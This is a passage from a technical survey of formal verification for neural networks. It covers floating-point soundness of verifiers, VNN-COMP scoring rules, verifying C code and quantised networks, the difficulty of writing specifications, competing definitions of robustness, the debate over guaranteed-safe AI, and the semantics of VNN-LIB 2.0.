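where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the three numbers above this comes to about 4, so the output must lie between about −3 and 5. That is correct for every order but much wider than the true range, which runs from 0 to 1. It also covers only plain sums, so a runtime that switched to Winograd's method would need a different bound.

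Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers on MNIST networks they had designed to behave differently in different environments. The eight included β-CROWN, whose method is part of α,β-CROWN. Every verifier wrongly approved at least two of the four networks it received. One of the networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU in PyTorch, behaved differently when it processed the images one at a time instead of in batches of ten.

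This is strong evidence that someone who supplies a network can hide its behaviour from a verifier, but it does not show how often honestly trained networks have the problem. One of the two networks that defeated every verifier also behaved normally in all eight environments the team tried, so in that case the failure involves a possible order of operations that nobody observed. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

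### Can a safety margin absorb the error?

A small safety margin may not cover a network's rounding errors, even though these are usually tiny in single precision. An engineer could verify a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claim robustness only up to 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard rejected this approach because nothing guarantees that the difference is large enough.

Manino and colleagues took 208 queries from VNN-COMP for which verifiers had found counterexamples, translated the networks into C and ran the counterexamples again. For all but two queries, at least one counterexample still worked. Rounding therefore seldom changed a "false" verdict on these small networks, but the experiment did not directly test whether proofs also hold for the code.

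In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested the proofs using a kind of certification that leaves generous margins. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast a function can change. Suppose the winning class leads the next by 2 points, and this lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit of distance. Changing the input by a distance of 0.3 then reduces the lead by at most 1.5, so the predicted class stays the same with 0.5 to spare. The true margin is usually larger, because the constant has to hold for all inputs and so tends to overstate the change near any particular one. Rounding errors would have to use up this whole margin to change the predicted class.

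Murray tried to refute certificates from a formally verified program by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates in exact fractions. The networks ran in single precision and classified images from MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

He first checked whether any false certificates existed, and found some for all three networks. They involved changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. With 16-bit arithmetic the changes were larger, from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, so the margin for error shrinks as engineers move to shorter number formats. He then searched around ordinary test images at the usual sizes of change, such as 0.3 for MNIST, and found no false certificates.

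In the last experiment, Murray changed the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger while keeping the real-valued network almost the same. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. He found counterexamples for 24 of them. He also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10, and his search may have missed others.

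Margins seem to be enough for networks trained in good faith and run in single precision, although failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. They do not protect against a manipulated network, and a program that models only real-number arithmetic cannot distinguish such a network from one trained in good faith.

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant for the real-valued network and separately bounds how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the real ones anywhere in the region. A larger constant would not be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. To certify a result, the method requires the winning class's lead to exceed the two effects combined. The resulting program rejected every certificate that he had refuted, took milliseconds per image, and lost little verified accuracy except on CIFAR-10,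 where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. He proved the theory in Rocq but has not verified the program, which is separate Python code.

The method covers only networks of fully connected layers with simple activation functions such as ReLU. Extending it to large models would be hard. *TAO* (2025) calculates bounds on rounding error for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, but only for one operation at a time, and describes carrying those bounds through a whole deep network as impractical.

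### Borderline answers at VNN-COMP

Competition organisers need a rule for answers that depend on rounding. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of the specification, so two tools could receive credit for contradictory answers. For example, the output y of the two-neuron network from earlier is the absolute value of x, so y ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, one tool could receive credit for proving this property while another received credit for the counterexample x = 1.0001.

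In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers run each submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0) on an ordinary processor and compare the outputs with the original query. If the outputs violate the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the outputs fall short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets the full 10 points, but its answer does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

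Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Without a tolerance on outputs, a tool could lose points for a mathematically valid counterexample because ONNX Runtime evaluated it slightly differently. With the tolerance, some wrong answers still earn points. For the property y ≤ 1, a tool that submitted x = 1 would earn full marks because the output, exactly 1, is within the tolerance, even though the property is true. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not the real-valued answer that most verifiers assume. Fixing the version of ONNX Runtime lets other people reproduce the verdict, but a different version or processor might give another one.

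The rule applies only to counterexamples. The competition checks a proof against ONNX Runtime only when another tool finds an exact counterexample, so it does not test whether the remaining proofs hold for the running network.

### Verifying the C code

Another approach is to verify the program text. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c turn a network into a C program for small devices. The program specifies the number format and the order of every addition, which the ONNX file does not. A *software verifier*, a tool that finds bugs in ordinary programs or proves that there are none, can analyse this program with exact floating-point rules.

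The property becomes part of the program. For the two-neuron network and the bound y ≤ 1.5, the file could look like this:

```
float net(float x) {
  return fmaxf(x, 0.0f) + fmaxf(-x, 0.0f);
}

int main() {
  float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x >= -1.0f && x <= 1.0f);
  if (net(x) > 1.5f) reach_error();
  return 0;
}
```

The first line of `main` allows the input to be any float, and the second restricts it to the allowed range. The verifier must either show that no such input leads to `reach_error` or find one that does.

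Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of such programs, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, to test how well this works. Its 912 instances range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and about half of the properties are true. For most instances the correct answer is certain, because the team designed the problem to have that answer, checked every possible 32-bit input or had a working counterexample. For 125 true properties from VNN-COMP, they had to rely on verifiers that assume real numbers. They gave each of eight software verifiers 900 seconds of processor time per instance.

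| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right on 11% of the instances, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on the rest. Of the verdicts they did give, 22% were wrong. Nearly all of the wrong verdicts reported bugs that did not exist. Only PeSCo reported unsafe programs as safe, which it did ten times.

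Part of the difficulty comes from functions such as the exponential, whose code is in a separate library that is not part of the verifier's input. Manino and colleagues added the C code for these functions from the MUSL library, which eliminated almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the affected instances. ESBMC then solved somewhat fewer instances, probably because it had more code to analyse.

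Network size is the larger obstacle. The benchmark includes 296 VNN-COMP instances on small control networks with 64 to 256 neurons per layer. CBMC returned correct verdicts on 80 of them, and the other seven tools on none. Verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic had already solved these instances. In another group of 108 instances, ESBMC solved 16, ten of which involved networks with only four neurons per layer.

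ESBMC had the best record among the tools that made no mistakes in this test, though the paper's authors all help to develop it. They say they ran it unchanged. The 2024 version, used in the table, solved 162 instances with no errors. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. Before 2024, a bug had caused hundreds of wrong verdicts, and nobody noticed it until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared.

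A proof about C code still depends on the compiler, which may reorder additions under some optimisation settings. Verifying C code suits microcontrollers, which run small networks from such code. It is much less suitable for a network that runs on a GPU through ready-made libraries, because there is no single C file to verify.

### Integers instead of floating-point numbers

Many of these problems go away if the network uses integers. *Quantisation* replaces the weights and intermediate values with integers, usually of 8 bits, mainly to save memory and energy. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so a device can add numbers in any order, or in parallel, and get the same result. The verifier can then reproduce the device's result bit for bit. The code still has to scale and round the values between layers, but it can do so by a fixed rule.

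Jia and Rinard describe how the same idea could remove errors from the results of floating-point hardware. Suppose a layer's inputs and weights are all multiples of 1/16. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 1/256. If the hardware's total error is certain to be less than 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer.

Verifying integer networks requires different methods, because tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN represent values as real numbers. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, researchers have used integer linear programming and SMT solvers that reason about individual bits. *Binarised* networks are the extreme case, with weights that have only two possible values. A SAT solver can check the robustness of some of these networks.

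The engineer also has to verify the quantised network. Rounding weights to 8 bits introduces much larger errors than single-precision arithmetic does, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised one.

### What floating-point networks can represent

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that rounding does not, in principle, limit how robust a network can be.

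The proof of the earlier theorem about nearly exact interval bounds uses real numbers too large for floating-point formats to store. Hwang and colleagues prove a version for floating-point networks that is stronger in some respects. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network exactly matches the function's values after they are rounded to floating-point numbers, and interval analysis of that network gives the exact smallest and largest output on every box of inputs. So for any robust classifier, whatever its form, some floating-point network makes the same predictions, and interval analysis can prove that network robust.

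The theorem holds even for networks with no activation function. Over the real numbers, such a network can compute only affine functions, but rounding removes this restriction. In single precision, for example, (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ rounds x to an even number, giving 0 for x = 0.5 and 2 for x = 1.5. Steps of this kind can be used to build other functions.

In practice, provably robust networks are still far less accurate than ordinary ones. Hwang and colleagues put the best at under 63% on CIFAR-10, compared with over 99% for ordinary networks. Their theorem shows that floating-point arithmetic does not make this gap unavoidable, but it does not provide a way to train a better network. The theorem also assumes that each neuron adds its inputs from left to right, so the network it describes might compute a different function on hardware that changes the order.

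## The view that the gap lies in the specification

A proof about the running code still needs a property to prove, and for many networks nobody has a satisfactory one. People usually train a network because they cannot write down the function they want. A carmaker may have a million labelled photographs of pedestrians but no definition of a pedestrian that a computer could apply. If this is the main obstacle, faster verifiers and more careful arithmetic will mostly produce proofs of properties of little interest.

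Suppose the carmaker tries to write the property anyway:

for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian".

The second half is easy to write, but the first half is a condition on perhaps a million pixel values. It has to include people in raincoats, people half hidden by a van and people at night, and exclude posters and shop dummies. A formula that did this would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the carmaker could install it instead of the network.

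Some tasks have a short specification. A sorting routine must output the same items as its input, in order, and this leaves open how to sort them. In perception, stating the task is about as hard as doing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not the way they recognise their own mother.

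One workaround is to learn the missing condition. For an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint, researchers trained an extra component, attached near the output layers, to recognise the inputs that a property is about. The proof then covers the inputs the component accepts, but people can only test, not prove, that those are the right ones.

Verification researchers have made the same complaint. Seshia, Desai and colleagues argue in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists finding a suitable formal statement of the problem as one of the biggest challenges in verifying AI.

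### The properties that people can write

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties in use into three kinds.

| Kind | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | near a given image, a compressed network picks the same class as the original | images unlike any known example, and whether the original was right |
| Hyperproperty | any two inputs within ε of each other get outputs within δ (global robustness) | whether either output is correct |
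| Domain-specific | the ACAS Xu rules | every situation for which nobody wrote a rule |

In computer science, a hyperproperty usually compares two or more runs of a program. Cordeiro and colleagues describe hyperproperties as guarantees for any input, not only for inputs near the data. Global robustness fits both descriptions. Fairness can also be a hyperproperty, for example when it requires that two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get the same decision. Local robustness also compares two outputs, but one of them, f(x̂), is a fixed vector that the verifier can compute in advance.

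A network that always gives the same answer satisfies both global robustness and the fairness property. If global robustness required nearby inputs to get the same class, rather than similar scores, only such a network could satisfy it, because a chain of small steps connects any image to any other. *Confidence-based robustness* avoids this by letting the class change where the network's confidence is low.

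Domain-specific rules come closest to what engineers want, but they depend on someone knowing the right rules. VNN-COMP includes expert-written properties for networks that choose video quality or control internet congestion, but *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) calls their quality and relevance unclear. Seshia lists other properties for single networks, such as monotonicity (raising one input never lowers the output) and invariance (rotating or shifting an image does not change the output). These properties describe how outputs should respond to changes in the input, but they do not define what counts as a pedestrian.

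### Small regions in place of the real inputs

With 256 brightness levels for each of 784 pixels, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST images, and nearly all of them look like static. The *data manifold* is the small subset of these images that the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the manifold, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. But for most tasks nobody can define the manifold, so people approximate it with a small region around each training example.

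The approximation is poor. Moving a 7 one pixel to the left turns some pixels from black to white, a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so with ε = 0.1 the shifted 7 is far outside the region around the original. The region also contains speckled versions of the original that no ordinary scanner would produce. Those matter if an attacker can choose the pixels, so the approximation is better suited to security than to everyday reliability.

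*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that verifiers could only prove regions too small to cover images from the test set. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), compares the approach to an "extremely overfitted" learning algorithm, one that memorises its examples without generalising.

### Four definitions of robustness

Even within a small region, "robust" has several meanings. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four definitions. Each one sets a condition for every x within ε of a known input x̂:

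- *classification robustness*: the correct class has the highest score
- *strong classification robustness*: the correct class has a score above η
- *standard robustness*: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ
- *Lipschitz robustness*: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because x is never more than ε away. The reverse is false. If the output climbs by 0.05 when the input moves by 0.001, a network can still satisfy standard robustness with δ = 0.1. But with L = 10, Lipschitz robustness would allow a change of only 0.01 over that distance. (Casadio and colleagues add that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz robust for any L. That cannot happen with an ordinary ReLU network, whose slopes are all finite.)

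Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, since no other class can then score above 0.5. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, because the correct class might score 0.42 and a wrong one 0.45.

Classification robustness and standard robustness are not linked in this way. As the earlier examples with two classes showed, either can hold where the other fails. Casadio and colleagues think standard robustness is the better test in such cases. A small change to a blurred 7 might raise the network's confidence from 51% to 91% without changing the class, but they argue that a little noise should not make a network so much more confident.

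The choice also matters for trained networks. Casadio and colleagues used Marabou to check small networks on 200 test images of clothing and 200 of traffic signs. The table shows the share of images for which Marabou confirmed each property.

| Property | Clothing, ordinary training | Clothing, Lipschitz training | Signs, ordinary training | Signs, Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 1.5% | 34% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
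| Standard robustness | 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A supplier could truthfully describe the last traffic-sign network as robust on 97% of images or on 4.5%, depending on the definition of robustness. The standard definition allowed scores to move by up to 10, enough to reorder two classes with similar scores. The Lipschitz training was also stricter than the standard test, because with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 it aimed for a change of at most 1.

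Training for strong classification robustness barely improved classification robustness, which rose from 1.5% to 2% on clothing images. This may be partly because these networks returned raw scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities, so a class could score above the chosen threshold η of 0.52 without having the highest score.

Networks look much more robust under random testing. When Casadio and colleagues sampled changed images at random, standard robustness held in 100% of cases and strong classification robustness in over 98%.

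They recommend avoiding both classification definitions where possible, because these can contradict themselves. Suppose the dataset contains a 7 and a 9 that differ by at most 0.15 in any pixel. With ε = 0.1, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so the specification requires the network to classify it as both a 7 and a 9, which is impossible. Standard robustness avoids this problem, but it does not alone guarantee that a car will read a stop sign as a stop sign.

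### Regions with no sentences in them

Text makes the small region itself doubtful, because verifiers work on the vectors that stand for sentences, as in the safeNLP benchmark.

Suppose a chatbot must admit to being a machine whenever someone asks. A verifier proves that the classifier recognises the question for every vector within 0.05 of the vector for "Are you a robot?" Almost none of the vectors in that region come from a sentence a user could type, because the region contains infinitely many vectors and there are only finitely many sentences of any given length. "Am I talking to a machine?" might be 0.4 away. If no other sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees no more about users' questions than running the classifier once on the original sentence.

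Enlarging the region to include the second question may also bring in "Do you like robots?", which needs a different reply.

Another option is to start from real rewordings. If each word in a ten-word sentence has three substitutes, there are 4¹⁰ versions, or about a million, and a computer can try them all. Longer texts have too many versions to try, so a verifier would need a box that contains all their vectors, and most of that box would again correspond to no sentence. Somebody also has to decide which substitutes keep the meaning, and no verifier can check that decision.

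### Taking the specification from somewhere else

Geng and colleagues try to get specifications from the trained network. They look for *neural activation patterns*, which specify which neurons are active, which are inactive and which may be either. If most examples of a class share a pattern, the verifier can try to prove that the network assigns that class to every input with that pattern.

The two-neuron network from earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), shows the appeal of using activation patterns as specifications. The inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 all make h₁ active and h₂ inactive. That pattern covers every positive input, including 0.7, which regions of radius 0.05 around the three examples would miss. It also covers 5,000, which may have nothing in common with the examples. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* looks for patterns that involve as few neurons as possible, because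 patterns with fewer conditions cover more inputs.

That paper goes too far in saying that an input with a verified pattern "provably belongs" to the class. The proof shows that the network assigns the class to the input, and the pattern came from the same network. If the network had learned to recognise ships by the water around them, photographs of empty sea could match the pattern for "ship", and the verifier would accept them.

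*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* reduces this circularity by using *reference algorithms*, existing programs for the same kind of task. For example, if every reference algorithm for streaming lowers the video quality when the connection is slow and little video is buffered, that can become a rule for the network. Engineers can judge whether such a rule makes sense and apply it to more than one network. The method depends on already having good algorithms, which is plausible for network traffic and much less so for recognising pedestrians. It could also penalise a network for departing from the reference algorithms when its decisions are better.

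### What a better language could change

Some of these difficulties come partly from notation. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express conditions on hidden neurons, which are needed to specify activation patterns, or hyperproperties without special tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0 can describe two runs in one query. The dataset declarations in Vehicle and CAISAR make it practical to write the union of small regions used in place of the data manifold.

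A language can also let a specification define robustness by name, so that a reader can see which of the four versions the proof covers. But a person still has to choose ε and decide that a small difference in pixels is a fair substitute for "looks the same".

Another option is to write the specification for the whole system. "Stay at least a metre from every person" is a condition on positions, so engineers can state it without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The proof then has to account for mistakes in perception, and researchers have developed *perception contracts* to do this.

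### Proofs of safety in the world

The most ambitious version of this idea would apply to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems should provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. Its 17 authors include Seshia and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, under the world model, the system meets the specification. The world model is necessary because an ordinary query relates only a network's inputs to its outputs, and harm is usually a consequence of an output rather than a feature of it.

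The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models checked by experts, or an abstraction proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people might want. Verification ranges from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to follow. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require at least a known limit on how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked.

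Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them, so the world model doesn't have to predict everything. For instance, a model might assume only that a pedestrian moves at no more than 3 metres per second. Someone 9 metres from the car's path then needs at least three seconds to reach it, whatever they intend. The drawback is that the car brakes for many people who would not have stepped into the road.

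This works less well for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs from a network. A measurable substitute for harm may work in normal conditions but fail once a capable system optimises for it. People can also use a second neural network to define the difficult concept inside a logical formula. This lets them finish the specification, but its meaning then depends on a network that has no specification of its own.

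### The case against expecting such proofs

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic description of the world accurate enough to support strong guarantees. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in the rover's onboard computer system, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis the paper cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

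Dickson thinks biology is much harder. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of the body it was simulating. A buyer with a valid proof would still have to check that their machine was the one the proof described. Dickson expects AI to help people write proofs, but he doubts that it will soon help much with models and specifications.

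Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if p is one in a million but 37% if p is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but people would have to estimate p from experience rather than prove it, and estimating it is hardest in the unfamiliar situations that a powerful AI system might create.

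They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a system can predict well without containing a model that people can inspect, and a harmful plan needs only one route to work, while a guarantee has to cover every route. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

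Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different goals. Dickson takes the strongest claims he criticises from an earlier paper, in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hoped for proofs that an AI system could never lie, escape or invent a bioweapon. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept upper limits on the probability of harm. One of the easier early projects they list is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of sequences to refuse, not a simulation of the body, but it offers no protection against unlisted pathogens.

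Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems with proof in mind. He said his own focus was protecting software, cryptography and hardware from AI attacks. Another reader objected that resisting attacks is different from doing no damage elsewhere. A program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, and it is unclear how anyone would write a specification that forbids this.

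In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) wants to include formal verification among safety methods but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Tegmark is more hopeful. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that extracted a Python program from a network trained to add numbers. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and most tasks that people give to neural networks lack the exact specification that addition has.

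Later publications have not settled the argument. The Singapore Consensus lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but says they remain difficult to build. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) stresses that guarantees are only as good as the model behind them. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must use symbolic AI or conventional software, because nobody has a workable theory of how neural networks behave. It also argues that the model must cover people's social and mental lives. It is hard to see how one model could meet both requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

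A learned world model would avoid some of that work, but good predictions alone would not make it trustworthy. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out that mistakes in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, and that these mistakes can persist when the model updates itself.

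## Whether a query and a model file can be given a fixed meaning

Someone has to write the agreed property in a file, and the verifier must interpret that file as the writer intended. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether it does while the query language lacks a semantics. Two verifiers may then check different properties when given the same file, and a proof assistant that receives the result "unsat" has no definition of what it establishes.

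VNN-COMP adopted VNN-LIB at its second edition, in 2021, but the language had no formal definition until 2026. Verifiers still improved greatly in that time. Most queries were simple, with limits on the inputs and comparisons between the outputs, and when two tools disagreed, the organisers could run the counterexample to see which was right.

### What version 1.0 left open

A query in VNN-LIB 1.0 was a list of assertions about variables such as X0 and Y0, where by convention X marked an input and Y an output. The notation came from SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, but no grammar defined exactly which files were valid. Ladner and colleagues report that every team had to write its own parser, and that the tools accepted slightly different languages. A file that worked in one verifier could fail in another, though the failure was visible.

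The lack of types was more dangerous, because the tools reported no error. The condition X0 ≤ 0.1 does not specify whether X0 is a real number or a 32-bit float, so different solvers could interpret it differently. Variables also had no shape. In a 28-by-28 image, X28 is the first pixel of the second row if the pixels are numbered row by row, but the first pixel of the second column if they are numbered column by column.

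Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input array and one output array. Comparing two networks therefore meant merging their ONNX files, as CAISAR does. Roy and colleagues object that merging stops a solver from sharing bounds between two copies of the same network. They add that without a semantics nobody could prove that a solver was correct, or even that simplifying a query preserved its meaning.

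### Why SMT-LIB had an easier task

An SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, including the network. For the two-neuron network from earlier, it could look like this:

```
(declare-const x Real)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real
  (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0))
(assert (and (>= x (- 1.0)) (<= x 1.0)))
(assert (> (+ (relu x) (relu (- x))) 1.5))
(check-sat)
```

Here `ite` means "if, then, else". The SMT-LIB standard defines `Real`, `+` and `>`, so the file describes exactly one mathematical problem. The drawback is that the file must contain every parameter of the network, even if there are 100,000 of them.

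VNN-LIB leaves the network in its ONNX file, so a query's meaning depends partly on ONNX. The ONNX specification describes the graph format in prose, and a tool can check that a file follows it. It is less clear what the operators compute. Alberti and colleagues counted 193 operators in 2025, and according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the descriptions of some, including max pooling and addition, refer the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. The ONNX project does ask contributors for a Python reference implementation of each new operator, with tests. These implementations help programmers, but nobody can use them directly as definitions in a proof.

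Operator definitions also change between versions. Softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. By default, ONNX's softmax used to make all four numbers in a 1-by-2-by-2 array add up to 1. Since version 13 of the operator set, it makes each pair add up to 1. A query about a network that uses softmax can therefore be true under one version and false under another.

### A list of what a model format must supply

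Roy and colleagues list what any model format must supply before a query about its models can have a meaning, and they call this list a *network theory*. VNN-LIB 2.0 takes a network theory as a parameter, so they don't have to define ONNX.

| What the format must supply | What ONNX offers |
|---|---|
| number types, and the set of values that each stands for | float32, float64, int32 and others |
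| a representation of arrays and models | tensors, and graphs in .onnx files |
| names for intermediate results, and a list of final outputs | text labels, and the graph's list of outputs |
| typing rules for numerals, arrays and models | for example, 1.1 can be a float64 but not an int32 |
| a test of whether two models are isomorphic | a comparison of their graphs |
| comparison and arithmetic for each number type | for floats, floating-point rules |
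| the function that a model computes for each named output | prose descriptions of the operators |

Each version of the ONNX operator set corresponds to its own network theory. The solver reads the version from the model file, not the query, and should report an error if a query involves two files with different versions. A new number format in ONNX requires a change to the network theory but not to VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues point out that a verification result should therefore state both the VNN-LIB version and the ONNX operator set version, which people sometimes leave out.

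### Reading the two-neuron query

A query in version 2.0 has a line giving the VNN-LIB version, then one or more network declarations, then the assertions. After the version line, the two-neuron query is

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The declaration gives f one input and one output, each an array holding a single 32-bit float. X and Y need not match any names in the ONNX file, so an engineer can re-export the network with different labels without changing the query.

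The typing rules apply before any solving starts. X has one element, so X[0] is valid and X[1] is not. Both sides of a comparison must have the same number type, and the language never converts one type into another. A comparison without variables, such as 0.0 ≤ 1.0, is invalid because nothing determines its type. The model file must also have the shapes and number types that the query declares.

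To find the meaning of the query, let m be the model file that the user supplies for f, and let ⟦m⟧ be the function that the network theory assigns to it. For any candidate input x, X stands for x and Y stands for ⟦m⟧(x). If x is 0.5, Y is also 0.5, so the first assertion is true and the second is false. The meaning of the whole query is the truth or falsity of a single statement:

there is a float32 value x with −1 ≤ x, x ≤ 1 and ⟦m⟧(x) > 1.5.

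The statement is false for the two-neuron network, so "unsat" is the correct answer. Here x ranges over about 2.1 billion floats rather than a continuum, and a computer could try them all for a network this small.

The network theory also decides what > means, and this can catch people out. Floating-point formats include the value NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as ∞ − ∞. Under the usual rules, y ≤ 1.5 and y > 1.5 are both false when y is NaN. If a network returned NaN for some input and at most 1.5 for all the others, the query would be unsatisfiable even though the property y ≤ 1.5 had failed. VNN-LIB has no "not", so a careful author would have to replace the last line with

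```
(assert (or (> Y[0] 1.5) (!= Y[0] Y[0])))
```

which works because NaN is the only value that differs from itself. The two-neuron network cannot return NaN for inputs between −1 and 1, but a network whose intermediate values overflow can.

Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda as well as on paper. Agda normally requires a definition to cover every case, so it would reject a semantics that omitted some kind of assertion. An Agda definition must also settle details that prose can leave open. For example, the paper builds long sums from two-number addition "in the obvious way", but for floats the result depends on the order of addition, which an Agda definition has to specify.

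The Agda formalisation gives people definitions they can prove theorems about. Vehicle's compiler, for example, already has a soundness proof in Agda, and Matthew Daggitt worked on both projects, so connecting the two would be a natural next step. However, Agda cannot check whether the definitions match what people intended, and the formalisation does not automatically cover the separate C++ parser and type checker that Roy and colleagues provide for tool developers.

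### Two copies of one network

Some properties, such as monotonicity, compare two runs of the same network. To look for a case where raising the input lowers the output, a query needs one network with two different inputs, and in version 2.0 the author gets this by declaring the network twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A float32 [1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
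  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C float32 [1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= A[0] -1.0) (<= C[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The assertions are satisfied by inputs A ≤ C for which the output at A is greater than the output at C. The two-neuron network computes the absolute value, so A = −1 and C = 0 give the outputs 1 and 0, and the answer is "sat". Raising the lower limit from −1.0 to 0.0 removes every counterexample, because the absolute value increases on the interval from 0 to 1. For a network with several inputs, the query would also require all the other inputs to be the same in both copies.

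Global robustness needs the same declarations. To ask whether inputs within 0.25 of each other always give outputs within 0.25 of each other, the author keeps both inputs between −1 and 1 and replaces the last two assertions with

```
(assert (and (<= (- A[0] C[0]) 0.25)
             (<= (- C[0] A[0]) 0.25)))
(assert (or (> (- B[0] D[0]) 0.25)
            (> (- D[0] B[0]) 0.25)))
```

This is unsatisfiable for the two-neuron network, since two absolute values never differ by more than the original numbers do.

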